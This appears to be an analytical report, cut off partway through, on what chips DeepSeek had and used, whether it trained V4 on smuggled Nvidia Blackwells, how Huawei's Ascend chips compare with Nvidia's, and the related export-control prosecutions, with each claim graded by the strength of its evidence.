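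*Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026) gives an English version of 118 remarks selected by Tencent Tech, a Chinese news outlet. In it Liang says that China is up to two years behind and "did it with a twentieth of America's compute". He seems to be describing the computing behind China's models in general, but people have since read this as a comparison between DeepSeek's fleet and that of a leading American company. On that reading, 20,000 chips at DeepSeek would imply about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the American company. The remark is also imprecise, since Liang variously puts the lag at six to twelve months, twelve to eighteen months and two years.

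The one-twentieth figure is the right order of magnitude. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than forty times as much on computing in 2025 as DeepSeek reportedly spent on infrastructure. If DeepSeek's chip fleet more than doubled in spring 2026, the ratio could have fallen to about twenty to one, although the American fleets were also growing.

Liang told the investors that he wanted as many chips as he could buy at a reasonable price, but they were hard to buy. He said DeepSeek's procurement department would have done an "awesome job" if the company managed to spend 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) in 2026. He also said that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. Huawei's offer was 8 percent of the 200,000.

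### Whether the transcript is genuine

DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, and Bloomberg had not verified it as of 25 July. That day, Fan and Li reported that the company had suspended its second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports about his comments to investors. His frustration suggests that at least some of the remarks were real, since a denial would have been enough to deal with a forgery, but it does not show that any particular number is correct.

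There is better evidence that the meeting took place and that the transcript reflects it. Liu's *DeepSeek Financing Story* (2026), published on 18 June, five weeks before the leak, described a four-hour online meeting in mid-May and repeated some of Liang's remarks, including that he and his colleagues were "just a group of very ordinary people". The transcript contains the same phrase. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported on 22 May that Liang had told investors he would put research before commercial products, and the South China Morning Post also quoted from the meeting before the transcript came out. Tencent Tech belongs to Tencent, the second-largest investor in the round, so its editors were well placed to learn whether the transcript was real.

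These accounts support the setting and Liang's general views more than they support the chip numbers. Liu's article mentions neither the 20,000 GPUs nor the 16,000 Ascends, and a forger could have copied the quotations from it.

*DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) checks a figure in the transcript against the company's analysis of February 2025. In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months. At that rate, the hardware would earn back six times its cost over a five-year life, close to the 6.45 times implied by the analysis. But the analysis was public, so a forger could have known it.

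DeepSeek's spending is a more useful check because the figures came out in August, after the leak. The company reportedly spent 11 billion yuan on infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate it would spend about 19 billion over the full year, just under the 20 billion that Liang had described as an excellent result.

Even a genuine transcript can contain mistakes, and this one's header warns of speech-recognition errors. Some are easy to find. In a partial translation by the newsletter The Low Down, an investor asks about a coding agent "catching up to the MILES/office level". The translators explain Miles as a DeepSeek training tool, but the question makes much more sense if the investor was naming Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models. Wu points out a passage in which Liang seems to defend "not open-sourcing", the opposite of what he says elsewhere. One English version also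 has him referring to 500 billion yuan where he must have meant the 50 billion that the round raised. Chinese groups large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, which makes it easy to lose or add a zero in translation.

A technical remark about V3 also looks wrong. In Wu's version, Liang says DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's chips but wrote its software with a tool called TileLang instead of Nvidia's programming system. But the V3 report describes custom code in Nvidia's low-level instruction language, and DeepSeek first released TileLang code with V3.2, in September 2025. Liang may have meant the later model, or the software behind Wu's version may have dropped the ".2".

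The figure of 16,000 Ascends is less likely to be a mistake of this kind. Cunningham (2026) reports in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Liang called them equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips, which matches the four-to-one ratio he gave elsewhere. A misheard number would probably not have fit that ratio. The transcript contains no similar check on the figure of 20,000 GPUs.

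### When the chips arrived

The table puts the main figures on the same scale. Those for the Ascends use Huawei's published speed.

| Date | Source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 暗涌Waves | 10,000 A100s | 3,200 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek's V3 report | 2,048 H800s, one cluster only | 2,048 |
| January 2025 | Wang, in Zafar | 50,000 H100s | 50,000 |
| January 2025 | *DeepSeek interview* | 10,000 A100s, perhaps 3,000 H800s | 6,200 |
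| January 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s, about 30,000 H20s | 24,500 |
| Mid-March 2026 | Leaked transcript | Not stated | Under 10,000 |
| 20 May 2026 | Leaked transcript | Not stated | About 20,000 |
| 2026, on offer | Leaked transcript | 16,000 Ascend 950s | 8,100 |

SemiAnalysis's total and Liang's are sixteen months apart, though they look similar. If DeepSeek had 24,500 H100-equivalents in January 2025, it must have lost or retired most of them to have fewer than 10,000 in March 2026. The January 2025 total would still be above 10,000 without the H20s, since the H800s and H100s alone come to 20,000. Leaving out the H100s instead gives 14,500.

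Both accounts could be right if they cover chips with different owners. Patel and colleagues counted chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, while Liang may have counted only DeepSeek's own. He may also have left out older chips or those busy serving users. Any of these omissions would make his figure of 20,000 lower than the number DeepSeek could use. Liang also had a reason to give a low number, since he was explaining to investors why DeepSeek needed more computing power despite its success.

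SemiAnalysis may instead have overestimated how many chips DeepSeek had, as DeepSeek's reported spending suggests. The company spent nearly ten times as much on infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026 as in all of 2025, as one would expect if most of its chips arrived in the spring of 2026. These figures cover only what DeepSeek itself paid for, so High-Flyer could still have bought a large number of chips. Still, they give some independent support to Liang's account of when the chips arrived, while no separate public source supports SemiAnalysis's figure of 10,000 H100s.

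The transcript does not show which chips arrived that spring. The first H200s imported under Chinese licences came in August, too late to be among them. H20s alone are unlikely to explain the increase, since 10,000 H100-equivalents would require about 67,000 of them. If Huawei had already delivered the 16,000 Ascends, they could explain most of it, but accounts of the transcript differ on whether Huawei had delivered them or only set them aside. The remaining possibilities are Nvidia chips rented abroad and chips that reached China unlawfully.

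### Four Huawei chips for one of Nvidia's

"Four Huawei cards equal one NVIDIA card," Liang says in Wu's version. Wu objects that Liang doesn't name the chips or the task. Liang does identify the chips elsewhere in the transcript, where he equates 200,000 Ascend 950s with 50,000 GB300s, the top Nvidia product of the Blackwell generation. The task matters more, and Cunningham tested the ratio separately for each kind of task.

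| Measure | Ascend 950s needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | about 2 |
| Arithmetic, on paper | about 5 |
| Serving users | 2.9 to 3.3 |
| Training a frontier model | 8 to 10 |

These figures are for the 950DT, the version of the chip with faster memory. The first two rows come from specifications. Huawei lists the Ascend 950 at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and a GB300 performs about five times as many. The last two rows are Cunningham's estimates from a model of how the systems behave, not measurements of the two chips doing the same work.

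A public benchmark gives a rough check on Liang's four-to-one ratio for serving. In it, a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends running DeepSeek's larger model, V4 Pro, would realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion a day, or 190 to 300 million per chip. On these figures, one GB300 processes as many tokens as 3.7 to 5.7 Ascends. The benchmark favoured Nvidia, with shorter prompts and software written for its chips, so the true ratio is probably lower. Four-to-one is a fair planning figure for serving.

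Training is harder on Huawei's chips. They have a five-to-one disadvantage in arithmetic speed, and they also use a smaller share of the speed they have. Huawei reported that a training run on about 6,000 Ascends used 30 percent of the chips' peak speed, compared with 35 to 39 percent for DeepSeek's H800s on V3. That difference widens the gap to about six to one. Cunningham attributes the rest of the gap to communication delays, breakdowns and recovery time, which hurt training more because all the chips must keep in step. By this estimate, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for a training run that 50,000 GB300s could theoretically finish in five.

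A real training run supports the same conclusion. The Chinese delivery company Meituan said it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham infers from their limited memory that they were probably Huawei's older 910B or something similar, and estimates that the run took 10^25 FLOP. Meituan did not disclose how long the run took, so Cunningham uses assumptions about efficiency to estimate that it required 1.7 million chip-days. V3's pre-training took a third as much computation but only about 111,000 chip-days on H800s. By these estimates, each H800 did about five times as much work per day as one of Meituan's chips, and a GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H800.

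The 16,000 Ascend chips Huawei offered DeepSeek were equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia GB300s for answering users but only 1,600 to 2,000 for training. Cunningham puts demand for DeepSeek's paid services at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The Ascends could handle 11 to 17 trillion a day if most of the traffic went to the smaller V4 Flash model. Using them this way would free Nvidia chips for training.

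Even for serving, the ratio may make the chips that DeepSeek could get in May look better than they are. According to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for reading users' prompts, and the 950DT, due only in the last quarter of 2026, for writing answers and for training. Any Ascend 950s delivered by May were therefore probably 950PRs, whose memory is only a fifth as fast as a GB300's. Consistent with this schedule, Liang told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

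## Whether DeepSeek trained on banned chips

Showing that DeepSeek trained a model on banned chips requires evidence of which chips it used and that it obtained them illegally. The type of chip is rarely enough to show illegality, because the legality of an H800 depends on when it reached China, and Chinese companies could rent even Blackwells abroad until 19 November 2026. The clearest breach would be a Blackwell in mainland China.

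DeepSeek's critics have made two main accusations: that it had H100s when it trained V3 and R1, and that it trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells. The evidence for the second is much better.

### H100s and the early models

The people who accused DeepSeek in January 2025 gave no public evidence. Alexandr Wang gave no source for his figure of 50,000 H100s, and Howard Lutnick did not tell senators how he knew that DeepSeek had found ways around the rules. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), a congressional committee on competition with China's ruling party, concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek ran on Nvidia chips "restricted from export to China". By then, that description also covered H800s bought legally in 2023.

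In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the export controls. The official showed no evidence and would not say whether the attempts had succeeded. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100".

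Both statements could be true, because a company can train one model on H800s and have H100s elsewhere. The official was talking about chips that DeepSeek could use, while Nvidia was talking about chips that DeepSeek had used, presumably for the models then in the news. Nvidia did not publish its review, and it knows less about what resellers did with its chips than about whom it sold them to.

V3's engineering supports DeepSeek's claim that it trained the model on H800s. An H100's links to other chips are more than twice as fast as an H800's, so a company training on H100s would have had less reason to use DeepSeek's workarounds, such as giving up 15 percent of each chip's processing units to manage traffic between chips. DeepSeek also published much of the communication software, and other engineers have used it. This makes it less likely that the company invented the story to hide H100s,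 though it could have.

R1's training gives even less reason to suspect hidden chips, because its two reinforcement learning runs took less than twelve days on 512 H800s. If DeepSeek had H100s, it would have needed them more for experiments or serving users. It has published very little about the hardware it used for either.

### Nvidia's help with the H800s

The committee later obtained records from Nvidia about its dealings with DeepSeek. The committee's chairman, the Republican John Moolenaar, described them in a letter of 28 January 2026 to Lutnick, who was by then commerce secretary. He wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek "extensive technical support" and that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek make large gains in training efficiency. Nvidia had also proposed to package DeepSeek's models for its own business customers. In Moolenaar's view, this help undermined the export controls by letting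 DeepSeek use outdated H800s to come close to the performance of the best models.

The letter quotes little from the records themselves. One quotation attributes the gains to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", and another gives V3's total of 2.788 million GPU-hours. Both also appear in DeepSeek's V3 report, so Nvidia's staff may have copied them from it. The quotations therefore don't independently confirm the GPU-hours or show how much of the efficiency came from Nvidia. But they show that Nvidia's internal records described V3 as trained on H800s, which fits what the company said in public.

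Helping DeepSeek with its H800s was not necessarily illegal, because DeepSeek could lawfully keep using any it had bought before the ban. Nvidia was also free to deal with DeepSeek. Moolenaar himself wrote that DeepSeek "was not on any U.S. blacklist" at the time and that nothing in the public record identified it as a military contractor.

Nvidia's help could have been illegal if the company had known that the chips had reached DeepSeek in breach of export rules, or that the work was for the Chinese military. The rules can also cover technical knowledge, so legality could depend on exactly what advice Nvidia gave. Moolenaar did not accuse Nvidia of any of this. He pointed to later reports that the Chinese military was using DeepSeek's models, and argued that if Nvidia could not foresee that, it could not reliably certify the buyers of its H200s either. According to the letter, Nvidia said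 it worked with DeepSeek to improve its own products and strengthen the community of developers around its chips.

### The reports of smuggled Blackwells

The accusation about V4 first appeared in December 2025, four months before the model's release. In *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips. It cited six unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. They said the chips first went to data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, and smugglers then took the servers apart and brought them into China. Neither this report nor Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) names the countries.

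Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no "substantiation" of data centres built to deceive it and then dismantled, adding: "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive" (*Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*). Nvidia was denying knowledge of one method of smuggling, which does not rule out that DeepSeek had Blackwells. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

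In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official, again unnamed, repeated the central claim. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quotes the official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells. The chips were probably in the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

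Nvidia declined to comment this time, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department responded. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not address whether DeepSeek had the chips, but said that Beijing opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and the "expansive use of export controls".

What Reuters called confirmation by the US government came from one anonymous official, who may have relied on the same sources as The Information or on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. The official may also have had a motive for speaking, since the administration was deciding whether to let DeepSeek buy H200s and people in Washington disagreed sharply about selling any advanced chips to China. Two former Biden officials quickly used the story to argue against the sales. Chris McGuire said companies that broke the existing rules would not keep to licence conditions, and Saif Khan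 said the reliance on smuggled chips showed how few good ones China could make.

The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs that it had used American chips and, as Virginia Business reported, claim publicly that it had trained the model on Huawei's. The first prediction was a poor test of the accusation, because finding no such signs would have seemed to confirm it. The second was at best partly right, since DeepSeek promoted V4's compatibility with Huawei's chips but did not credit them in its published account of pre-training.

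### What DeepSeek published about V4

DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and V4 Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. For V3, the company had reported the type and number of chips and the GPU-hours. The infrastructure and pre-training chapters of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on the new models, give none of these details.

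DeepSeek could have had several reasons to leave them out. Naming Blackwells might have exposed its suppliers to prosecution. Naming any Nvidia chip would have been awkward in China, where the government wanted DeepSeek to use domestic chips. DeepSeek may also have wanted to tell competitors less than it had in 2024. The omission is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation.

The engineering details are more informative, and they suggest that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips. DeepSeek says it made the correction phase of training exactly repeatable by giving each "SM" its own area of memory. SM, or streaming multiprocessor, is Nvidia's name for a processing unit on its chips. The correction phase happens only in training, so this code was not just for running the finished model. DeepSeek also checked its new software against code written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and built V4's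 training framework on the one it had used for V3.

It is harder to tell from these details which generation of Nvidia chip DeepSeek used. V3 limited each token's experts to four servers, and V4 drops that limit. The extra communication would be easier to handle on Blackwell racks, in which fast links join 72 chips. However, DeepSeek had also found a better way to overlap communication with computation. It divides the experts into small groups, or "waves", so that a chip can work on one group while the data for the next arrives. By its own measurements, communication then takes less time than computation, and slower links do little harm.

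V4's number formats are just as ambiguous as evidence. In post-training, DeepSeek prepared the experts to run in 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia's Blackwells and Huawei's Ascend 950 can process directly but Nvidia's Hoppers cannot. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) quotes a Chinese technology blogger who took the 4-bit format as a sign that DeepSeek was preparing to run the model on Chinese chips while still training it on Nvidia's.

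### How much computing V4 needed

V4 Pro was a larger training job than V3, but not an enormous one. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about three times the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that the same rule gives for V3. If each H800 ran at the speed it reached on V3, about 340 trillion operations a second, pre-training V4 Pro would take 7.9 million GPU-hours and cost $16 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

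The table shows how long this would take on different sets of chips, each working at about 35 percent of its peak 16-bit speed. The second and third rows use SemiAnalysis's estimate of the chips DeepSeek could use in early 2025.

| Chips | Days to pre-train V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s, the cluster that trained V3 | 161 |
| 10,000 H800s | 33 |
| 30,000 H20s | 73 |
| 2,250 Blackwells | 64 |

DeepSeek could have owned all the Hopper chips in the table legally. V4 Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, needed another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The V3 cluster alone could have trained both V4 models in about 200 days, less than half the sixteen months between the releases of V3 and V4.

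These times are probably too short, because the rule of thumb leaves out the computation for attention, and DeepSeek trained V4 on texts of up to a million tokens. DeepSeek also reported "notable instability challenges". When the prediction error suddenly jumped, the system returned to a slightly earlier point in training and switched to a safer method of choosing experts, which slowed training by about 20 percent while in use. If attention and instability together added 50 percent to the training time, the V3 cluster would have needed ten months to train the two models.

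Experiments would have taken much more computing than the final runs. If the final runs were 10 to 23 percent of the total, as at other developers, the whole programme needed 43 to 100 million GPU-hours, equivalent to roughly 3,700 to 8,500 H800s running full-time for sixteen months. That is more chips than DeepSeek has disclosed but fewer than SemiAnalysis thought the company had, so legal Hopper chips could still have been enough.

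V4's quality therefore cannot show that DeepSeek used Blackwells. In a December 2025 paper, DeepSeek said it planned to improve its models' knowledge by "scaling up the pre-training compute". Tom's Hardware thought this suggested that DeepSeek expected to get better chips, but DeepSeek could have tripled its training compute by running old chips for longer.

### Whether Huawei's chips did the training

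Huawei's Ascend chips are the other legal possibility. 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site, reported that V4 was late partly because DeepSeek had been moving its training software from Nvidia's chips to Ascends. In mid-2025, according to ChinaTalk's translation, the company suffered a "relatively serious case of training failure". An unnamed insider told 36Kr that DeepSeek was having to adapt to different chips again at the time and that its staff disagreed about the direction of training.

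Other press reports, from August 2025, described a similar problem with a different outcome. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of them, Huawei's Ascend servers could not handle the training of a planned model called R2, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascends for running models. Both accounts depend on sources the public cannot check, but in both, DeepSeek tried to train on Huawei's chips and ran into trouble. The 36Kr account does not make clear whether the move eventually succeeded.

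ChinaTalk concluded that DeepSeek had not trained on banned chips. It wrote that V4 "was still trained on Nvidia chips", though elsewhere in the same article it said only that the model "probably" relied on them. It assumed these were old Hoppers because it thought DeepSeek had avoided the smuggled chips and foreign data centres that other Chinese developers used. ChinaTalk offered no direct evidence about the chips, but its conclusion that they came from Nvidia is consistent with the code DeepSeek described.

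Ascends may still have done some of the later stages of training. Cunningham notes that Reuters reported their use in part of V4's training, and that "training" can mean several stages. In one of these, reinforcement learning, a model spends most of its time generating trial answers. This is much like serving users, which Ascends do fairly well. DeepSeek wrote that it had tested one of V4's communication routines on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and that the routine made generating such answers up to 1.96 times as fast. It released only the Nvidia version of the routine.

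The most detailed public account of training V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips comes from outside DeepSeek. A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute published *SLAI T-Rex* in July 2026. The team used Ascend 910C chips to further train the finished V4 models on scheduling, transport and similar planning problems. They adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4 Pro, so the work put much the same load on the hardware as pre-training does.

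With the available open-source software, the chips ran at only 11.67 percent of their peak speed. The team raised that to 34.22 percent, about the same as DeepSeek's H800s reached on V3. Communication between chips had taken up 52 percent of the working time. V4's new attention method also slowed the chips. It picks out scattered pieces of earlier text, so they spent much of their time fetching data while their arithmetic units sat idle. The team rewrote many of the most important routines, some with the help of an AI agent.

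At the higher rate, 5,000 Ascend 910Cs could do as much arithmetic as V4 Pro's pre-training required in about 87 days, compared with about 257 days at the original rate. Huawei's hardware could therefore have done the job in principle, at least with software as good as the institute's. But the institute started with a model that DeepSeek had already trained, so its results are not evidence that DeepSeek did the pre-training on Ascends. The low original rate is slight evidence against it, because it means DeepSeek either had no efficient method for training V4 on Ascends or had not shared one.

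### Traces in the weights

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published its analysis *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. It found that DeepSeek had created the starting values of both V4 models on Blackwells. This new kind of evidence does not depend on anonymous sources.

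Before training begins, software fills the model's weights with random-looking numbers. A formula produces them from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed on the same type of chip always gives the same result. The chip divides this work among hundreds of thousands of threads, which run in parallel. Each thread has its own fixed list of numbers. It fills one position, skips the positions that belong to other threads, and then fills another. On a chip with more threads, each thread skips further, so the same numbers end up in different places.

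The number of threads depends on the number of processing units, with 2,048 threads per unit in a large job, so each family of chips has its own pattern.

| Chips | Processing units | Threads | Matching DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H800, H200 | 132 | 270,336 | V3 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | V4 Flash |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | V4 Pro |

Training changes most of the weights but leaves a few almost untouched, such as those for tokens that never occur in the training text. The others keep a faint statistical link to their starting values. DePue's team tried about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts to find the one that best reproduced what remained of the starting values. According to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026), the team then tested the best combination on weights it had kept out of the search.

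With so many attempts, some combination will match fairly well by luck. The team measured each match in sigma, which is how far a result lies from ordinary random variation, and expected the best lucky match to reach about 8 sigma. For V4 Flash, V4 Pro and four other Chinese models that matched Blackwells, the strongest matches were between 49 and 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For V4 Flash, the team reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips.

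One other possible explanation is that DeepSeek used specially configured chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, which can reproduce both Blackwell layouts. The team tested this by comparing values that Nvidia and AMD chips compute slightly differently. Owen reports that for V4 Flash, 363 of 377 such values matched Nvidia's version and none matched AMD's. The test was inconclusive for V4 Pro. But to reproduce the Blackwell layouts, DeepSeek would have had to configure a whole cluster of AMD chips in an unusual way, and those chips are also barred from export to China.

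DePue used to work for one of DeepSeek's competitors, but this matters less than it would for a private tip, since anyone can download the weights and repeat the analysis. The findings also make The Information's six sources more credible, because they said DeepSeek was using Blackwells months before it published the weights.

The method identifies only the chips on which a model's starting weights were created, and a developer could do the training on others. A model's history can also involve more than one kind of chip. Most of the weights of Kimi K2.7-Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, go back to Hoppers, but a small part matches a Blackwell. However, creating the starting weights is normally the first step of a training run, on the same cluster, and separating the two has no obvious benefit. Most likely, DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Blackwells, as the official had told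 Reuters, and ChinaTalk was wrong about the old Hoppers.

The match with Hopper only partly supports DeepSeek's account of V3. H100s, H800s and H200s have the same number of processing units, so the weights cannot show whether DeepSeek started training V3 on legal H800s or banned H100s.

### Where the Blackwells were

Whether anyone broke American law depends on where the Blackwells were, because renting them abroad was probably still legal. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu said in China Money Network's article. The article appeared nine days before the Commerce Department restricted large rentals. Nobody can tell from the weights where the chips were, so the claim that smugglers brought them to China still depends on the accounts of the six people who spoke to The Information and the official who mentioned Inner Mongolia.

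Their accounts agree and are fairly specific. The official also had access to intelligence, and governments sometimes learn where large computing clusters are. But the official said only that the Blackwells were "likely" in Inner Mongolia, which suggests even the government was not certain.

Some other evidence would fit rental better than smuggling. The Information's sources said that smugglers preferred eight-chip servers to Nvidia's large GB200 racks because they were easier to move, according to Tom's Hardware. The chips that match V4 Flash come in eight-chip servers. But V4 Pro, the larger model, matches the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia sells mainly in the large racks. Perhaps the smugglers moved some racks anyway, or DeepSeek used smuggled chips for one model and rented chips for the other.

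The cost is also hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's reported spending. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4 Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells and V4 Flash 1,000 to 1,500. These estimates are rough because they rely on the models' size and assumptions about how long the runs lasted, and the number for V4 Pro could be anywhere from 750 to 6,000. Unemployment Labs puts the price of a Blackwell at about $70,000, based on a reported purchase in Malaysia. At that price, 3,000 would cost $210 million, and smuggled ones would probably cost more. But The Information later reported that DeepSeek spent a total of about $170 million on AI infrastructure in 2025.

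Renting would have been much cheaper than buying. Using 2,250 Blackwells for 64 days takes about 3.5 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $14 million at $4 an hour. High-Flyer may instead have bought the chips, as it had bought DeepSeek's earlier ones, or a third party may have owned them and let DeepSeek use them in China. The spending figures, which are unconfirmed, make it less likely that DeepSeek itself bought several thousand Blackwells in 2025, but they don't rule out smuggling by someone else.

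The leaked transcript of Liang's investor meeting does not settle the question either. It implies that DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents in mid-March 2026. 3,000 Blackwells would make up about 6,800 of them, which is possible but would leave little room in that total for High-Flyer's A100s and the H800s that trained V3. If Liang was counting only the chips DeepSeek owned, the Blackwells may have belonged to someone else.

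### How well each claim is supported

In the table, "documented" means that a published document or record directly supports the claim, and "inferred" means that someone drew the claim from other facts. An inference can be stronger than an anonymous statement, as it is for V4's starting weights.

| Claim | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s | DeepSeek's technical reports, Nvidia's records and V3's design | Documented, mainly by DeepSeek |
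| It obtained those H800s legally | Nvidia's unpublished review and the dates when sales were legal | Inferred |
| It trained V3 or R1 on H100s | Suspicions in early 2025, with no public evidence | Inferred, weakly |
| It had large volumes of H100s and tried to use shell companies | One US official | Attributed to an unnamed source |
| Nvidia gave it technical help with its H800s | Nvidia's records, as Moolenaar described them | Documented |
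| It had a serious training failure in mid-2025 while adapting to other chips | Insiders who spoke to 36Kr | Attributed to unnamed sources |
| Ascend chips can post-train V4 Pro at 34 percent of peak speed | *SLAI T-Rex* | Documented |
| DeepSeek created V4's starting weights on Blackwells | Patterns in the published weights | Inferred, strongly |
| It pre-trained V4 on Blackwells | One US official, supported by the patterns in the weights | Attributed to an unnamed source and inferred |
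| Smugglers brought those Blackwells into China | Six people who spoke to The Information, and a US official who placed the chips there | Attributed to unnamed sources |

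## Investigations into chips diverted to China

The first official inquiry was about DeepSeek itself. At the end of January 2025 Reuters reported, citing one unnamed person, that the Commerce Department was looking into whether DeepSeek had used American chips barred from China. The department does not appear to have published any findings. Later cases mostly began with a dealer or a data centre, and investigators then had to trace the chips to their Chinese users. Prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have charged at least 22 people, but none of the public charges appears to accuse anyone of supplying DeepSeek.

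### Servers sent through Singapore

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. Local media linked the case to DeepSeek. American lawmakers had already singled out Singapore in a letter calling for stricter licensing. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), the investigation began with an anonymous tip that did not come from any government. The tip was about servers going to Malaysia and possibly on to an unknown final destination.

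The defendants are charged with lying to suppliers. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that executives of the Singapore group Aperia allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The alleged fraud ran from November 2023 to February 2025. Another defendant allegedly told Super Micro that his company would keep its servers and lease them out. Prosecutors told a court in March 2025 that the case involved about $390 million in transactions. Police have since seized about S$1 million ($0.8 million) from bank accounts and barred the sale of a house worth S$55 million ($42 million).

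Prosecutors charged Aperia's chief financial officer in April 2026 and four companies in July. On 13 November they charged a fifth person and two other companies where he held senior posts. Those two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Police say the man had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of fraud. He faces up to ten years in prison on each of 41 charges.

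If each server held eight chips, the usual number, the 917 servers contained about 7,300. That is more than three times as many as DeepSeek reports using to train V3, and the dates overlap with V3's development. But AsiaOne and Chua mention DeepSeek only as background. To prove fraud, prosecutors must show that the defendants deceived the suppliers about the end user, but they don't have to identify the real one, so even convictions might leave the link to DeepSeek unproven.

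### American prosecutions

The American cases involve much larger sums. The Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with the Department of Commerce on 17 November 2026 that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors".

In one of the smaller cases, prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They said 400 A100s had reached China and that officers had stopped later shipments of H100s and H200s. On 8 December the Justice Department announced that it had shut down a ring that had exported at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Amo, a Democrat.

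The largest case concerns Super Micro, an American server maker that buys Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to the company, including one of its co-founders, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI servers into China, as Nellis reported for Reuters. *US Senators Demand Suspension of Nvidia Export Licences as Smuggling Case Unfolds* (2026) puts the alleged total at $2.5 billion.

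The table converts these sums into rough chip counts, using assumed prices of $30,000 per chip in the December 2025 case and $32,000 to $70,000 per chip, including its share of a server, in the Super Micro case.

| Case | Alleged shipments | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, from February 2025 | 917 servers resold by Aperia | 7,300, at eight per server |
| Florida, November 2025 | A100s that reached China | 400 |
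| Smuggling ring, December 2025 | $160 million of H100s and H200s | 5,300 |
| Super Micro, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers | 36,000 to 78,000 |

The Super Micro case alone could involve as many chips as the highest estimate of DeepSeek's whole fleet. If the charges are true, smugglers could have supplied many times the several thousand Blackwells that DeepSeek allegedly used for V4. That makes the allegation against DeepSeek more plausible, but many Chinese companies wanted such chips, and the quantities do not show which of them got any.

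In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), senators complained that President Trump had allowed exports of the H200 to China only hours after the Justice Department's December announcement of its case over "these same chips". The new policy did not make earlier unlicensed shipments legal.

### Megaspeed

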